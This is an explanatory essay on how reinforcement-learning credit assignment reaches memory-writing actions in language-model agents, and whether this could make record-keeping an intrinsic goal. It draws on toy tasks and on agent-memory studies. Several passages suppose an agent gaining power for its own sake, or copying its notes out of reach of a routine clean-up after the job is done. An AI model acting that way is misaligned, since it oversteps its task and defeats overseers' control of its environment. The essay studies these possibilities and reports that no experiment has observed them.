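# How reinforcement learning credit assignment for memory-writing actions could make record-keeping intrinsically valued

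## Memory-writing agents and the question of intrinsic value

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward, and credit assignment determines how much a reward strengthens or weakens each earlier action. An AI agent working on a long task may write notes to a file early on, read them much later and receive a reward only at the end, for the result. Training then strengthens the note-writing along with the agent's other actions. One argument in AI safety is that this kind of training can turn a useful means into something the agent pursues for its own sake. If this happens with note-keeping, the agent would want records to exist whether or not anybody will use them.

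No experiment found so far has shown that a language model values record-keeping for its own sake. Experiments do show that reward for a finished task can be credited to the act of writing to memory, and that it changes how often agents write and how much the writing helps them.

### Agents, context and records

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A program gives the model a task, and the model produces text that the program recognises as a request, such as to open a file or run a test. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and gives it all back to the model. Each such round is a step.

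The model has only this text, called the context, and what it learned in earlier training to work from. The context has a maximum length, and quality tends to fall before that maximum is reached. Anthropic describes models recalling information less accurately as the context grows, and attributes this partly to the design of the network, which relates every token to every other, so that n tokens make n² pairs. A coding agent fills its context quickly with file listings and test output. Eventually the program clears the text or replaces it with a summary, which is called a context reset. After a full reset, only records carry information forward. A record is anything the agent writes for itself or a later instance of itself to read, and a memory write is the action of creating or changing a record.

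Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) give a small example without language in *The Act of Remembering*. An agent on a grid receives a reward of 1 for reaching a cookie, but a force pulls the agent down, so nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. A button switches the force off. The agent cannot observe whether the force is on, so once it leaves the button, it has no record of what it did there. A single bit of memory that the agent can set to 0 or 1 solves this problem. In their formal scheme, the agent chooses one action on the world and one on the memory at every step. It is still rewarded only for reaching the cookie, not for setting the bit.

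In a language-model agent the memory write is a piece of text like any other. Following the format in the documentation of Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a coding agent's request could look like this:

```
{ "command": "create",
  "path": "/memories/notes.md",
  "file_text": "Login fails because clock.py ignores time zones." }
```

The program stores the file and returns a one-line confirmation. Other commands let the model view, edit, rename and delete files. The model produces the request token by token, just as it produces a sentence of advice to a user, and a training method can raise or lower the probability of either one in the same way.

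Agents do some of this writing because they are told to. Whenever a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic adds an instruction to record progress, with the warning "ASSUME INTERRUPTION" and an explanation that a reset may come at any moment. Taking notes under that instruction shows that an agent is obedient, and perhaps sensible, but not that it values notes for their own sake. Models also don't always use a note tool when they have one. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave several models a note tool for answering questions about whole books and described it in the instructions, but GPT-5.5 wrote no notes on a test set of 337 questions.

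### Policy, rollout and final reward

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action based on its current input. For a language-model agent, the policy is the network itself, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation. At a given step, the agent might open another file with probability 0.6 and write a note with probability 0.4. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, which changes these probabilities.

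A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the first instruction to the last action. When it ends, a grader gives it a final reward, such as 1 if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests and 0 if it does not. The aim of training is a policy with the highest average reward over many tasks. In the simplest version, the grader never evaluates the notes. Some methods, including Zhang and colleagues', also reward the notes themselves. This changes the question considerably, because the writing is then no longer rewarded only through its results.

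### A running example

Suppose a coding agent has 200 steps to fix a bug in a large program. By step 20 it has found the cause, and it can write what it knows in a file called notes.md. At step 100 the surrounding program resets the agent's context. If the agent wrote the notes and reads them after the reset, it succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise it has to find the cause again, and it succeeds 50% of the time. These figures are invented, but researchers have trained agents in a similar situation.

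Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained small models at the Chinese company JD.com on shopping, coding, research and machine-learning tasks. The models had only ordinary files as memory and were rewarded only for the task. In one coding rollout, the agent reproduced a logging fault, patched it, and saved the state of its work in CONTINUATION.md before its context was replaced. Afterwards it read the file, checked the repair and passed the hidden tests. When the researchers blanked the saved files at the first context replacement, average success across the four kinds of task fell by 14.1 percentage points, so the agents were relying on the files' contents.

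Their agents had to write the continuation file at every replacement, whereas notes.md in the running example is optional. But the agents could also keep other files, and their use of these did grow. The share of episodes in which an agent stored something beyond the compulsory file, retrieved it and acted on it rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last.

Writing notes.md raises the agent's success rate by 30 percentage points, but only because the agent later reads the file. If it opened the file after only half of its resets, the gain would be 15 points. If it never opened the file, writing it would gain nothing and use up a step. Writing the file therefore has instrumental value, which means it is valuable only because it helps bring about something else.

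### What training could leave behind

Suppose training raises the probability that an agent writes notes.md at step 20 from 0.4 to 0.95. At least three different dispositions would produce the same rise. They may be indistinguishable in the training rollouts, but they lead to different behavior when the task changes.

The agent may have learned to write when writing helps, in which case its record-keeping is purely instrumental. If told that the job will take 60 steps and that no reset is coming, it goes straight to the repair without creating notes.md.

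The agent may have acquired a habit, an action that a situation triggers regardless of the result's current value. On the same 60-step job, it writes notes.md at step 20 anyway, because an unfamiliar program and a fresh discovery resemble the situations in which it wrote notes during training. It does nothing more with the file, and if something deletes notes.md at step 30, it continues the job without replacing it.

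Or the agent may want records to exist. An agent values something intrinsically when it pursues it as an end, and so keeps pursuing it even when it knows that doing so serves no further purpose. For example, the tests have passed, the agent has correctly concluded that nobody will open notes.md again, and a routine clean-up is about to delete the file. The agent still uses some of its leftover steps to copy the file to a folder that the clean-up does not touch.

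None of these actions would be conclusive on its own. An agent might copy the file because it doubts that the job is over, or because it is still obeying an instruction to assume interruption. One network might also do all three things in different circumstances. Still, the example shows that saying an agent values its records means more than saying that it writes often or writes records that have no use.

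### Keeping records and adding to them

In everyday use, "hoarding" covers both preserving existing records and adding new ones, but training would have to teach these behaviors separately. Reward strengthens what an agent did in rollouts that went well, so each behavior must have occurred in such rollouts to be reinforced.

In the running example, suppose that at step 60 the agent runs a command that clears stray files from its working folder. In some rollouts it exempts notes.md and keeps its 80% chance of success, while in others it deletes the file and its chance drops to 50%. Over many rollouts, the reward will favour preserving the file, but this gives the agent no reason to write a second one. If one file already holds what matters, success stays at 80% with two files or ten, and each extra file takes another step to write.

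Expansion requires tasks in which keeping more records leads to more success, and such tasks exist. Luo and colleagues trained a separate agent that could use only the continuation file. It averaged 41.8% success, compared with 54.4% for the agent that could also keep other files. Having files beyond the first evidently helped, though the comparison gives no reason to think that a twentieth file would.

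Some pressures also discourage agents from accumulating records. Zhang and colleagues gave their note reward only to rollouts with fewer than five notes. Anthropic suggests that developers whose agents leave clutter add the instruction "Do not create new files unless necessary." Maintaining a memory well also often involves deleting records. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists merging duplicate entries and discarding those of little use among the normal operations of an agent's memory. An agent rewarded for doing this well has been rewarded for deleting. So it seems quite possible for training to produce a strong tendency to protect one working file and no tendency to accumulate records.

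### The argument in four links

The case for an intrinsic drive to keep records can be set out as a chain:

1. The final reward reaches the memory write.
2. It strengthens something general, which covers more than that one file in that one task.
3. This general something acts as an end.
4. It persists where records are useless.

The first link has good experimental support. In a variant of their method, Luo and colleagues left the agent's memory-handling responses out of the weight update and changed nothing else. Average success fell from 54.4% to 21.1%, not far above the untrained model's 17.4%. However, as *All-in-One Memory* (2026) points out, a correct final answer does not show which memory operations made a rollout useful, so training may reinforce a note that did nothing in a successful attempt along with the one that mattered.

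The evidence for the second link is partial. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argues that reward "chisels circuits into the AI" rather than working as an incentive does on a person. Circuits are the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. On that view, the second link depends on which circuits training produces. They could be as narrow as "fill in CONTINUATION.md when the program announces a reset". Voluntary file use grew across Luo and colleagues' four kinds of task, which suggests something broader, but all of that growth occurred in the agents' training environments.

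The third link is conjecture. The closest existing argument is one TurnTrout makes about power. It starts from the premise that people will train agents to complete tasks reliably. Many tasks involve gaining power, so the agents will gain it and training will repeatedly reinforce them for doing so. The last premise is that the reinforced circuits will come to prioritize power for the AI's own sake. TurnTrout calls this "likely" in one version of the post and gives it "a decent chance" in the Alignment Forum version. The earlier premises apply to records with little change, since long tasks do involve keeping records. The argument then depends almost entirely on the last premise, which TurnTrout supports with an invented story, an analogy to flattery in chatbots and some admittedly vague predictions. TurnTrout also concedes the central difficulty, which is that an agent that gains power for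 the task takes the same actions as one that gains power for itself, so reinforcement could strengthen either motive.

The essayist gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and an ordinary instrumental drive. Turner's examples have an agent reserving slightly more computing power than it needs, "just in case". Gwern considers this a form of insurance, usually unused but sometimes needed, that any capable agent should have. He also argued that every agent must stop deliberating at some level and act. Muscles contract without further deliberation, for example, and nobody thinks this makes the movement less instrumental. In the discussion under *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, a reader paraphrased Turner as answering that the desire belongs to the agent as a whole, that its circuits are not themselves agents with desires, and that the power-seeking serves no wider plan.

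For record-keeping, gwern's objection holds in many cases. An agent that makes a second copy of notes.md at step 90, ten steps before a reset, is simply being prudent. The objection is much weaker when an agent makes the copy after the job is over, having worked out that nobody will read it, because the copy no longer protects against anything. The distinction is therefore real, but it matters in practice only if agents sometimes behave this way, and no experiment found so far has observed one doing so.

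The fourth link is also conjecture, and training results give some reason to doubt it. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone drove the use of context resets, which are the reason for taking notes, almost to zero within 20 training steps. When they first taught the model by example to take notes and restart, reinforcement learning initially reduced the surplus restarts. Their explanation for the first result is that the untaught model wrote useful notes so rarely that training had nothing to reinforce, and it learned to avoid the tool. A drive to keep records that developed on its own would not look like this. But reward can only correct surplus behavior during training, because the weights no longer change once training stops. If an agent doesn't meet a situation where its notes are useless until after release, it has had no such correction.

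## How a late reward reaches an earlier memory write

In the running example, the agent writes notes.md at step 20, and the reward arrives at step 200. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling studied a small version of this problem in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999). They gave a learning agent one bit of external memory and extra actions to set and clear it. They compared this to tying a string around a finger. The agent changes what it will see later, so that it can act well without remembering anything itself.

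### The cart and the bit

In one of their tasks, load-unload, a cart moves along a line of five locations. The cart starts at the unloading place at one end, drives to the loading place at the other, picks up a load and brings it back. It receives a reward only on its return.

The cart cannot observe whether it is loaded. Between the two ends, everything looks the same in both directions, so a policy that uses only the current observation has to treat both journeys alike. If it always chooses the same direction in the middle, the cart can reach only one end. Choosing at random works eventually, after a lot of wandering. With the memory bit, the solution is easy. The cart sets the bit at the unloading place and goes right while it is set, then clears it at the loading place and goes left.

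Setting or clearing the bit earns no reward by itself, so the agent has to learn these actions from the reward at the end. Peshkin and colleagues compared two ways of doing this.

SARSA(λ) keeps a table of estimates of the reward that will follow each pair of observation and action. λ controls how far ahead the method uses actual rewards to correct these estimates. With λ = 0, each estimate moves towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next pair. With λ = 1, the method updates each estimate after the trial ends, moving it towards the total reward that followed. This credits the reward for bringing the load home directly to clearing the bit at the loading place, just as it does to each move to the left.

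VAPS(1), a version of a method called Value and Policy Search, counts how often the agent took each action in a trial and subtracts the count expected under its policy. It changes each action's number in proportion to the difference. Suppose the cart clears the bit at the loading place with probability 0.1, does so once, and the trial succeeds. The difference is 0.9, so the action gets a large boost. If the probability was already 0.9, the difference is only 0.1 and the boost is smaller.

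Peshkin and colleagues ran each method 50 times for 1,000 trials. Most runs of both methods reached the shortest possible trial, nine steps, though a few found it and then lost it. The methods worked best when they relied on the whole trial's outcome (λ = 1 for SARSA) rather than on the estimate for the next observation.

The researchers then added a second loading place, where picking up a load led to a punishment at the end. VAPS(1) still came consistently close to the best policy, but SARSA(1) did not. Even a good policy sometimes picks up the wrong load while exploring. SARSA(1) then penalizes every choice along the way equally, including correct uses of the bit, while VAPS(1) penalizes the unusual choice most. A late reward can therefore teach an agent to write, but a method that spreads blame evenly can also penalize a correct write for a mistake in another action.

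### When a false record looks valuable

Toro Icarte and colleagues later found that standard methods could not reliably learn to use a single bit of memory even in their small gravity task, where the agent has to remember whether it has switched off the force pulling it down. They partly blame the freedom the bit gives the agent, which can record that the force is off before it has touched the button. Its input then matches a situation where reward is close instead of one where reward is far away, though the force is still on.

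Their recall task shows how this misleads a learning method. Every situation looks identical, and the agent earns 1 only if it performs actions A, B and C in that order. Its memory holds one saved action. Under the best policy, a memory containing B means that A and B are done and only C remains, so the situation is worth 1. If the agent instead performs B first and saves it, it can no longer earn the reward, and the true value is 0. But a method that looks only one step ahead still assigns a value close to 1, because the memory contains B. With a discount of 0.99 per step, starting with B scores 0.99 and starting with A scores about 0.98, so the method switches from the best policy to one that earns nothing.

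In these small experiments, this comes closest to an agent coming to prefer a record to the fact it is supposed to record. But it is an estimation error, and the researchers could reduce it. Looking 20 steps ahead worked far better in the gravity task than looking five ahead. Using a memory that could store only observations the agent had made also helped.

### The policy gradient

Training methods for language models usually adjust the probabilities of actions directly, with a policy gradient. The form given by Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, can be written as:

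```
Δθ = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) · (Rₜ − b)
```

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability the policy assigned to the action at step t, given what the agent had seen. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. Rₜ is the total reward from step t onwards, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. Every action in a rollout becomes a little more likely if the rollout does better than the baseline, and a little less likely if it does worse.

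Memory writes need no special treatment. *End-to-End Policy Gradient Method for POMDPs and Explainable Agents* (2023) gives a formula for an agent with a separate memory. The formula takes the gradient of the joint probability of the action and the new memory state, and multiplies it by the return of the whole rollout.

In the running example, the agent writes notes.md with probability 0.4. Suppose for now that it always reads the file after the reset, so it succeeds 80% of the time if it wrote and 50% if it didn't. Its average success is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62, which serves as the baseline. A single number inside the network can stand for the agent's preference for writing. In the usual way of turning such preferences into probabilities, the gradient for this number is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 after a write and −0.4 after no write. (This is the same count minus expectation that VAPS(1) uses.)

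| At step 20 the agent | Probability | Gradient | Average reward minus baseline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| writes | 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.043 |
| does not write | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.12 | +0.029 |

The average push towards writing is +0.072. The general formula is p(1 − p) × 0.3, where p is the current probability of writing and 0.3 is how much writing raises the expected reward. Leaving out the baseline makes individual updates noisier but doesn't change this average, since 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 is also 0.072.

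The factor p(1 − p) makes the push small when the agent writes very rarely or almost always. If the agent writes only 1% of the time, the push falls to 0.003, because few training episodes include a write. At 95%, the push is 0.014, because there is little left to change.

The delay weakens a reward's effect on an earlier write only if the method discounts. To reduce noise, many methods multiply a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that separates it from the action. Hung and colleagues point out that with a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away shrinks to about 1/e, or 37%, of its value. Over the 180 steps from step 20 to step 200, it shrinks to 0.99¹⁸⁰, or about 16%. The push towards writing at step 20 therefore drops from 0.072 to about 0.012, while an action at step 190 keeps 90% of its credit. Discounting works against note-taking in particular because notes are written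 long before the rewards they help to earn.

### How a critic brings the reward forward

A critic is a second network that estimates the reward still to come. With one, the write does not have to wait for step 200. The usual signal at a step is:

```
δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)
```

V is the critic's estimate, rₜ is any reward received at that step, and γ is the discount. Suppose the agent has rarely written notes, so at step 20 the critic estimates its chance of success at 0.5. Then the agent writes notes.md. Rollouts with notes succeed 80% of the time, and the critic has trained on enough of them that its estimate rises to 0.8. There is no reward yet, but with γ set to 1 the write immediately receives credit of 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3.

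As the agent writes more often, the critic's estimate before the decision rises, so each write produces a smaller signal. At a writing probability of 0.4, the estimate before the decision is 0.62, and writing raises it by 0.18. At 0.95, the estimate is 0.785, and the gain is 0.015. Once the agent always writes, the estimate is 0.8 before and after, and the signal is zero. If the agent then fails to write, it receives a signal of −0.3. The critic therefore maintains an established habit of writing without strengthening it.

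The estimate of 0.8 predicts success, and whether it also amounts to valuing the file is a separate question. Its accuracy matters because most of the credit for the write may come through it. Generalized advantage estimation, a common method, multiplies the signal δ from each later step by γλ once for every step of delay, then adds up the results. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a signal 180 steps later has a weight of about 0.0001, so the test result reaches the write almost entirely through what the critic has learned from other rollouts. With λ = 1, the signals add up to the final reward minus the estimate at step 20, so the actual outcome counts in full.

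The choice of λ matters when a note confidently blames the wrong file. If the critic doesn't detect the error, it raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.8, and with a small λ the false note receives +0.3. The negative credit goes to the actions near the failed test. With λ = 1, the note receives 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The recall task has the same problem on a smaller scale, and it could matter for coding agents because good critics are hard to train. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) writes that developers turned to methods without a critic partly because reliable estimates are hard to get for sequences of thousands of tokens.

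Hung and colleagues at DeepMind tried a more direct method, Temporal Value Transport, in which reading a memory sends credit back to the time when the agent stored it. In one of their tasks, an agent explores two rooms and may come across a coloured square. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples for points, and finally has to pick the matching colour from four. When the apples were worth five points each, the variation in apple rewards masked the small reward for the match, and ordinary agents never learned to look for the square. When an agent reads strongly from its memory, Temporal Value Transport adds the critic's estimate at that moment, as a fictitious reward, to the steps at which the agent stored what it is reading. Agents with this method learned to seek out the square.

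During the exploration phase, the agents' critic also overestimated the discounted reward that followed, because it had learned from the fictitious rewards too. On tasks that needed no long memory, stray memory reads could misdirect credit, and the method did slightly worse on one of them. These agents stored everything automatically at every step, so they never chose whether to write. The method strengthened looking for the square or, in another task, picking up a key that would open a door later.

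### Comparing sixteen rollouts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which needs no critic. It runs the same task several times and computes each rollout's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, so a tool call that creates notes.md, the one that fixes the bug, and a stray comment between them all get the same credit.

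Suppose the agent finds the cause by step 20 in all 16 rollouts of the running example. It writes notes.md in ten of them, and eight of these succeed. It doesn't write the file in the other six, and three of these succeed. Eleven of the 16 rollouts succeed, so the baseline is 0.6875. Before dividing by the standard deviation, each success has an advantage of +0.3125 and each failure has an advantage of −0.6875.

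| Group | Successes | Failures | Summed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 that write | 8 × 0.3125 = 2.5 | 2 × −0.6875 = −1.375 | +1.125 |
| 6 that do not write | 3 × 0.3125 = 0.9375 | 3 × −0.6875 = −2.0625 | −1.125 |

Both sums make writing more likely, since lowering the probability of "no write" raises the probability of writing. Among the ten rollouts that write, the eight successes make the write more likely and the two failures make it less likely, but the successes have the larger total effect.

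If W of the 16 rollouts write and N do not, the writers' advantages sum to W × N ÷ 16, multiplied by the difference between the writers' and non-writers' success rates. Here that is 10 × 6 ÷ 16 × 0.3 = 1.125. If all 16 write, N is zero, so the sum is zero however useful the notes are. With 13 successes and three failures, the successes add 13 × 0.1875 and the failures subtract the same amount. The sum is also zero if no rollout writes, and training then has no evidence that notes would have helped.

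When all 16 rollouts write a note and only some succeed, the advantages no longer favor the decision to write. They can still improve what the agent writes, if the successful rollouts tend to have clearer notes than the failed ones. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a variant that discards such groups.

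### Chance, and rewards that mean nothing

If notes make no difference to success, the two success rates are equal on average and the expected push is zero. Chance can still favor writing or not writing in any particular group. Suppose eight rollouts write, eight do not, and each succeeds with probability 0.5. The writers' summed advantage averages zero, but its standard deviation is 1.0, almost as large as the 1.125 from useful notes in the earlier example. Over 100 such groups, the chance effects would typically add up to about 10 in either direction, while the effect of useful notes would add up to 112.5. Training may therefore need to run for a long time before it separates useful notes from useless ones fairly well.

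Dividing by the standard deviation can make chance matter more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong, which enlarges the advantages. If 15 rollouts write to memory and succeed, and the only one that doesn't write fails by chance, the failed rollout's advantage is −0.94 before the division and −3.9 after it.

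Long tasks make the reward signal noisier. Zhang's survey describes a software repair setup where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, so a single reward covers every action from a crucial discovery to routine formatting. The survey also describes agents that became repetitive under this kind of training because the signal was too noisy to distinguish productive actions from redundant ones. Redundant notes could presumably persist for the same reason.

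There is also some evidence that the effects of random rewards don't always average out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on a set of maths problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code without running it, and the share of answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90% with the random rewards.

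Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from changing an action's probability by more than a set proportion. With a 20% limit, an action's probability can rise from 0.65 to 0.78, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how this asymmetry could favor whatever a model already does often. It also cites experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

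*Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the matter as open. One rival explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another study calculated that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal. I think familiarity with the test explains the rise in scores better than the rise in code-writing.

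If clipping does have this effect, an agent that often took notes before reinforcement learning could end up taking more for no benefit. However, nobody in this dispute tested memory writes, and the effect appeared in only some model families.

### Writes that nobody reads

All the figures so far assume that the agent reads notes.md after the reset. If it does so only with probability q, and writing costs c in lost chances of success (because it uses up a step, for instance), the gain from writing is:

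```
0.3q − c
```

With a penalty of c = 0.02 per write, writing is worthwhile only if the agent reads the file at least one time in 15. A write that nothing later depends on adds no reward and still incurs the penalty.

*Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs* (Aberdeen and Baxter, 2025) gives a precise version of this, with a proof from 2002. Its agents have internal memory states, with one set of parameters for moving between them and another for choosing actions. If neither an agent's choice of action nor its next memory state depends on its current memory state, the gradient for the memory parameters is exactly zero. At that point, the agent can't learn from reward what to store. A single update can end this condition, though, and the agent is permanently stuck only under slightly stricter conditions.

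They found that agents starting close to this condition got stuck. In their Heaven/Hell task, an agent has to visit a signpost, remember which way it points, and turn left or right at a junction some steps later. Three memory states are enough in theory. But agents with 20 states failed in every run when each state could lead to any other, and the computed gradient was zero to machine precision. The researchers then limited each state to three randomly chosen successors, so that different experiences left different traces from the start. With this change, a method with a full model of the task solved it in all ten runs, and a method that learned by trial and error solved it in eight.

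A coding agent can face a similar trap, because writing a file helps only if the agent later reads it, and reading helps only if there is something written to read. Suppose the agent does each with probability 0.05. The gain from writing is then 0.3 × 0.05 − 0.02 = −0.005, so training makes writing rarer, although an agent that always wrote and always read would gain 0.28. This may be why context resets disappeared in the MEMENTO experiment when the model was trained with reinforcement learning alone. Developers can avoid the trap by training the model on examples first, as the MEMENTO researchers did, or by having the program paste the file into the new context, which sets q to 1.

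By the same formula, training may discourage useless notes only weakly. On a 60-step job with no reset, q is effectively zero and the gain from writing notes.md is −0.02. On the long job, with reliable reading, the gain is +0.28, 14 times as large in magnitude. If the agent can tell the two jobs apart, it should eventually learn to write only on the long one, but it will learn to write there much faster than it learns not to write on the short one. If the short job has steps to spare, c is zero and the final reward does not discourage writing.

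### Is everything in a successful rollout strengthened?

A single GRPO update strengthens everything the agent did in a rollout that beat its group's average reward, a pointless note as much as a vital one. A successful rollout doesn't beat the average if all the others succeed too.

Over many rollouts, training does not favour a pointless note on average, because the same note also turns up in failures and because training equally strengthens its absence in other successes. This holds even when writing and success have a common cause. Agents that find the bug early have more to write down and also succeed more often, so writers would do better than non-writers even if nobody ever read the notes. Suppose that an agent which has found the bug early beats the baseline by 0.2 whether or not it writes, and writes 80% of the time. The push towards writing is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032, the push away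 from it is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and they cancel. Simply comparing the success rates of writers and non-writers would wrongly credit the notes, which is why the 16 rollouts above all had to start from the same position.

Zhang describes a direct way to measure the effect of one action. Restore the full state of the agent and its environment just before the action, continue once with the action and once with an alternative, and average the difference in reward over many repetitions. Text logs alone may not be enough, because if the agent's choice depends on something the log leaves out, the same log can be consistent with the action having helped or harmed.

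The claim does hold for things that the agent always does together. Suppose that every version of notes.md contains one useful line about clock.py and 40 lines listing the files in the folder. Comparing rollouts then can't separate the effect of the useful line from that of the listing, so training strengthens both. Once some rollouts leave the listing out, the effects can be separated, but training removes the listing only if including it lowers the final reward.

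## How language-model agents are trained to write and manage memory

The running example contains one file and one decision, but an agent that has to remember long conversations makes hundreds of decisions about whether to store a remark, correct an old entry or leave its records alone. Labelling the right choice every time would be impractical, so researchers train such agents on whether their later answers are correct.

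### Editing a memory bank

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses two language models. A memory manager maintains a bank of short entries about the people in a conversation, and an answer agent later uses the bank to answer questions. For each new piece of information, the manager sees the related entries and chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP (no change). It also writes the text of any new or revised entry.

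The answer agent's weights stay fixed while the manager trains. After the manager carries out its operation, the answer agent uses the changed memory bank to answer a question. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so the operation affects the reward only through that answer.

The reward does not have far to travel. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, builds a bank from the preceding turns of the conversation, and the manager adds a single operation to it. With GRPO, the manager tries several operations on the same bank, so all the attempts start from the same position, like the 16 rollouts in the running example. (The pseudocode in the appendix describes a longer procedure, in which the manager works through the conversation turn by turn.)

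The researchers trained on 152 questions from LoCoMo, a set of long, multi-session conversations, and tested on 1,307 others. In one conversation, Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. The untrained manager treated the second adoption as a contradiction, deleted two entries about Buddy and added one about Scout. The trained manager kept the existing entry and updated it to include both dogs.

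Training with an exact-match reward did not teach the memory manager to write concisely. After a woman named Joanna said she was allergic to turtles and cockroaches, the trained manager wrote an entry that listed both allergies twice and classed cockroaches as reptiles. The reward does not discourage such entries as long as the answers are correct.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Memory-R1 scored 45.0 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Mem0, which chooses the same four operations by following instructions, scored 30.4. However, a version trained to imitate GPT-5 reached 42.8, so reinforcement learning added only about two points over imitation. Memory-R1 also trained the answer agent, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of better memory writes.

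### One reward across many context resets

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a harder case in *MemAgent*, where many memory writes can separate a fact from the answer that depends on it. Their model reads a long document in chunks of 5,000 tokens. After each chunk, it rewrites a memory of about 1,000 tokens, and the program then clears everything from the context except the question and the memory. After the last chunk, the model answers the question from the memory alone.

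Only the final answer earns a reward, 1 or 0. The training method is a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation and applies the same advantage to every segment of the rollout.

A document of 60,000 tokens, the length used in training, has 12 chunks. Suppose the third chunk contains the answer and half of the rollouts in the group succeed. In a successful rollout, all 12 writes receive +0.5, including those after chunks that contained nothing relevant. In a failed rollout, the model may have recorded the answer after chunk 3 and lost it when it rewrote the memory after chunk 9. Both writes then receive −0.5.

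This crude rule worked well. The trained 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 80.5% on documents of 7,000 tokens to 71.1% on documents of 3.5 million, which it read in about 700 chunks. Without the memory procedure, the original model's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 2.3% by 896,000 tokens. When Yu and colleagues used the procedure without reinforcement learning, accuracy still fell a lot on longer documents, so the procedure alone does not explain the difference.

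They also placed half of the key facts at the very start of a document and half at the very end. In a document of 448,000 tokens, the early facts had to survive about 90 rewrites, yet accuracy was no lower than with facts in random places. The model evidently learned what to keep even though all the writes shared one reward. It could not have learned to write more often, though, because the program requires a write after every chunk and limits the length of each write.

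Several of the researchers work at Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, so this is partly an account from a model developer. It gives the reward, how the advantage spreads, and the sizes of the chunks and memory. But the experiments used Alibaba's openly available Qwen2.5 models and do not show how ByteDance trains agents for its own products.

A critic allows the credit to differ from one write to the next. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) used a critic to train an agent that searches for information over several turns. At each turn, the agent writes an internal state that combines its notes with its reasoning, and the program deletes the older material. To calculate the credit, the researchers joined all the turns into one long text and masked, for each token, the text that the program had deleted before the agent wrote that token. They excluded the search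 results from the weight update because the agent did not write them.

The agent earned reward for correct answers and nothing for brevity. It trained on questions in pairs and was then tested on as many as 16 at once. It answered an average of 1.97 of the 16 correctly, which is poor, but an untrained model twice its size averaged 0.57. The most text the agent had to hold at once rose only from about 640 tokens with two questions to 1,040 with 16. The program's deletions account for much of this compactness. The agent could still have copied much of the old material into each new state, but Zhou and colleagues found that it stored selected facts under each question instead.

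### When rollouts no longer share a memory

In *Memory-R2*, which shares some authors with Memory-R1, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) argue that GRPO's comparison of rollouts is no longer valid once the rollouts have written different memories. GRPO treats the rollouts in a group as attempts at the same task under the same conditions, but a memory write changes the conditions for every later step.

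In the running example, suppose that at step 20 the agent records the right file as the cause in notes.md in one rollout and the wrong file in another. After the reset, the agent adds the same useful line about how to run the tests in both rollouts. The first rollout succeeds, and the second fails because its notes name the wrong file. GRPO then raises the probability of writing the useful line in the first rollout and lowers it in the second.

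The researchers describe such credit as noisy or biased. Noise is the better-supported criticism. Subtracting a group average doesn't change the average update, so a written line that helped would still be reinforced over enough rollouts. But an agent may make hundreds of writes in a rollout, each inheriting errors from earlier ones, and separating their effects could take far more rollouts than is practical.

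Memory-R2 works through a conversation session by session. One model plays two roles under different instructions. As fact extractor, it lists what is worth remembering, and as memory manager, it inserts, updates or deletes entries in a memory bank. A separate answer agent, whose weights stay fixed, then uses the bank to answer questions. The reward is the F1 score of the answers minus a penalty for an oversized bank. Each question counts towards the reward for the session that contains its evidence.

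Training begins with 16 rollouts of the whole conversation. The program then picks about half of the sessions at random. For each one, it restores the memory bank that one of the rollouts had just before that session, and the model redoes the session four times. This resembles the restore-and-retry test in Zhang's survey, except that the model retries a whole session.

Both kinds of rollout produce an advantage:

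```
Global:  A(t, i) = [R(final bank of rollout i, Qₜ) − μ] / σ
Local:   A(t, j) = [R(bank right after rerun j, Qₜ) − μ] / σ
```

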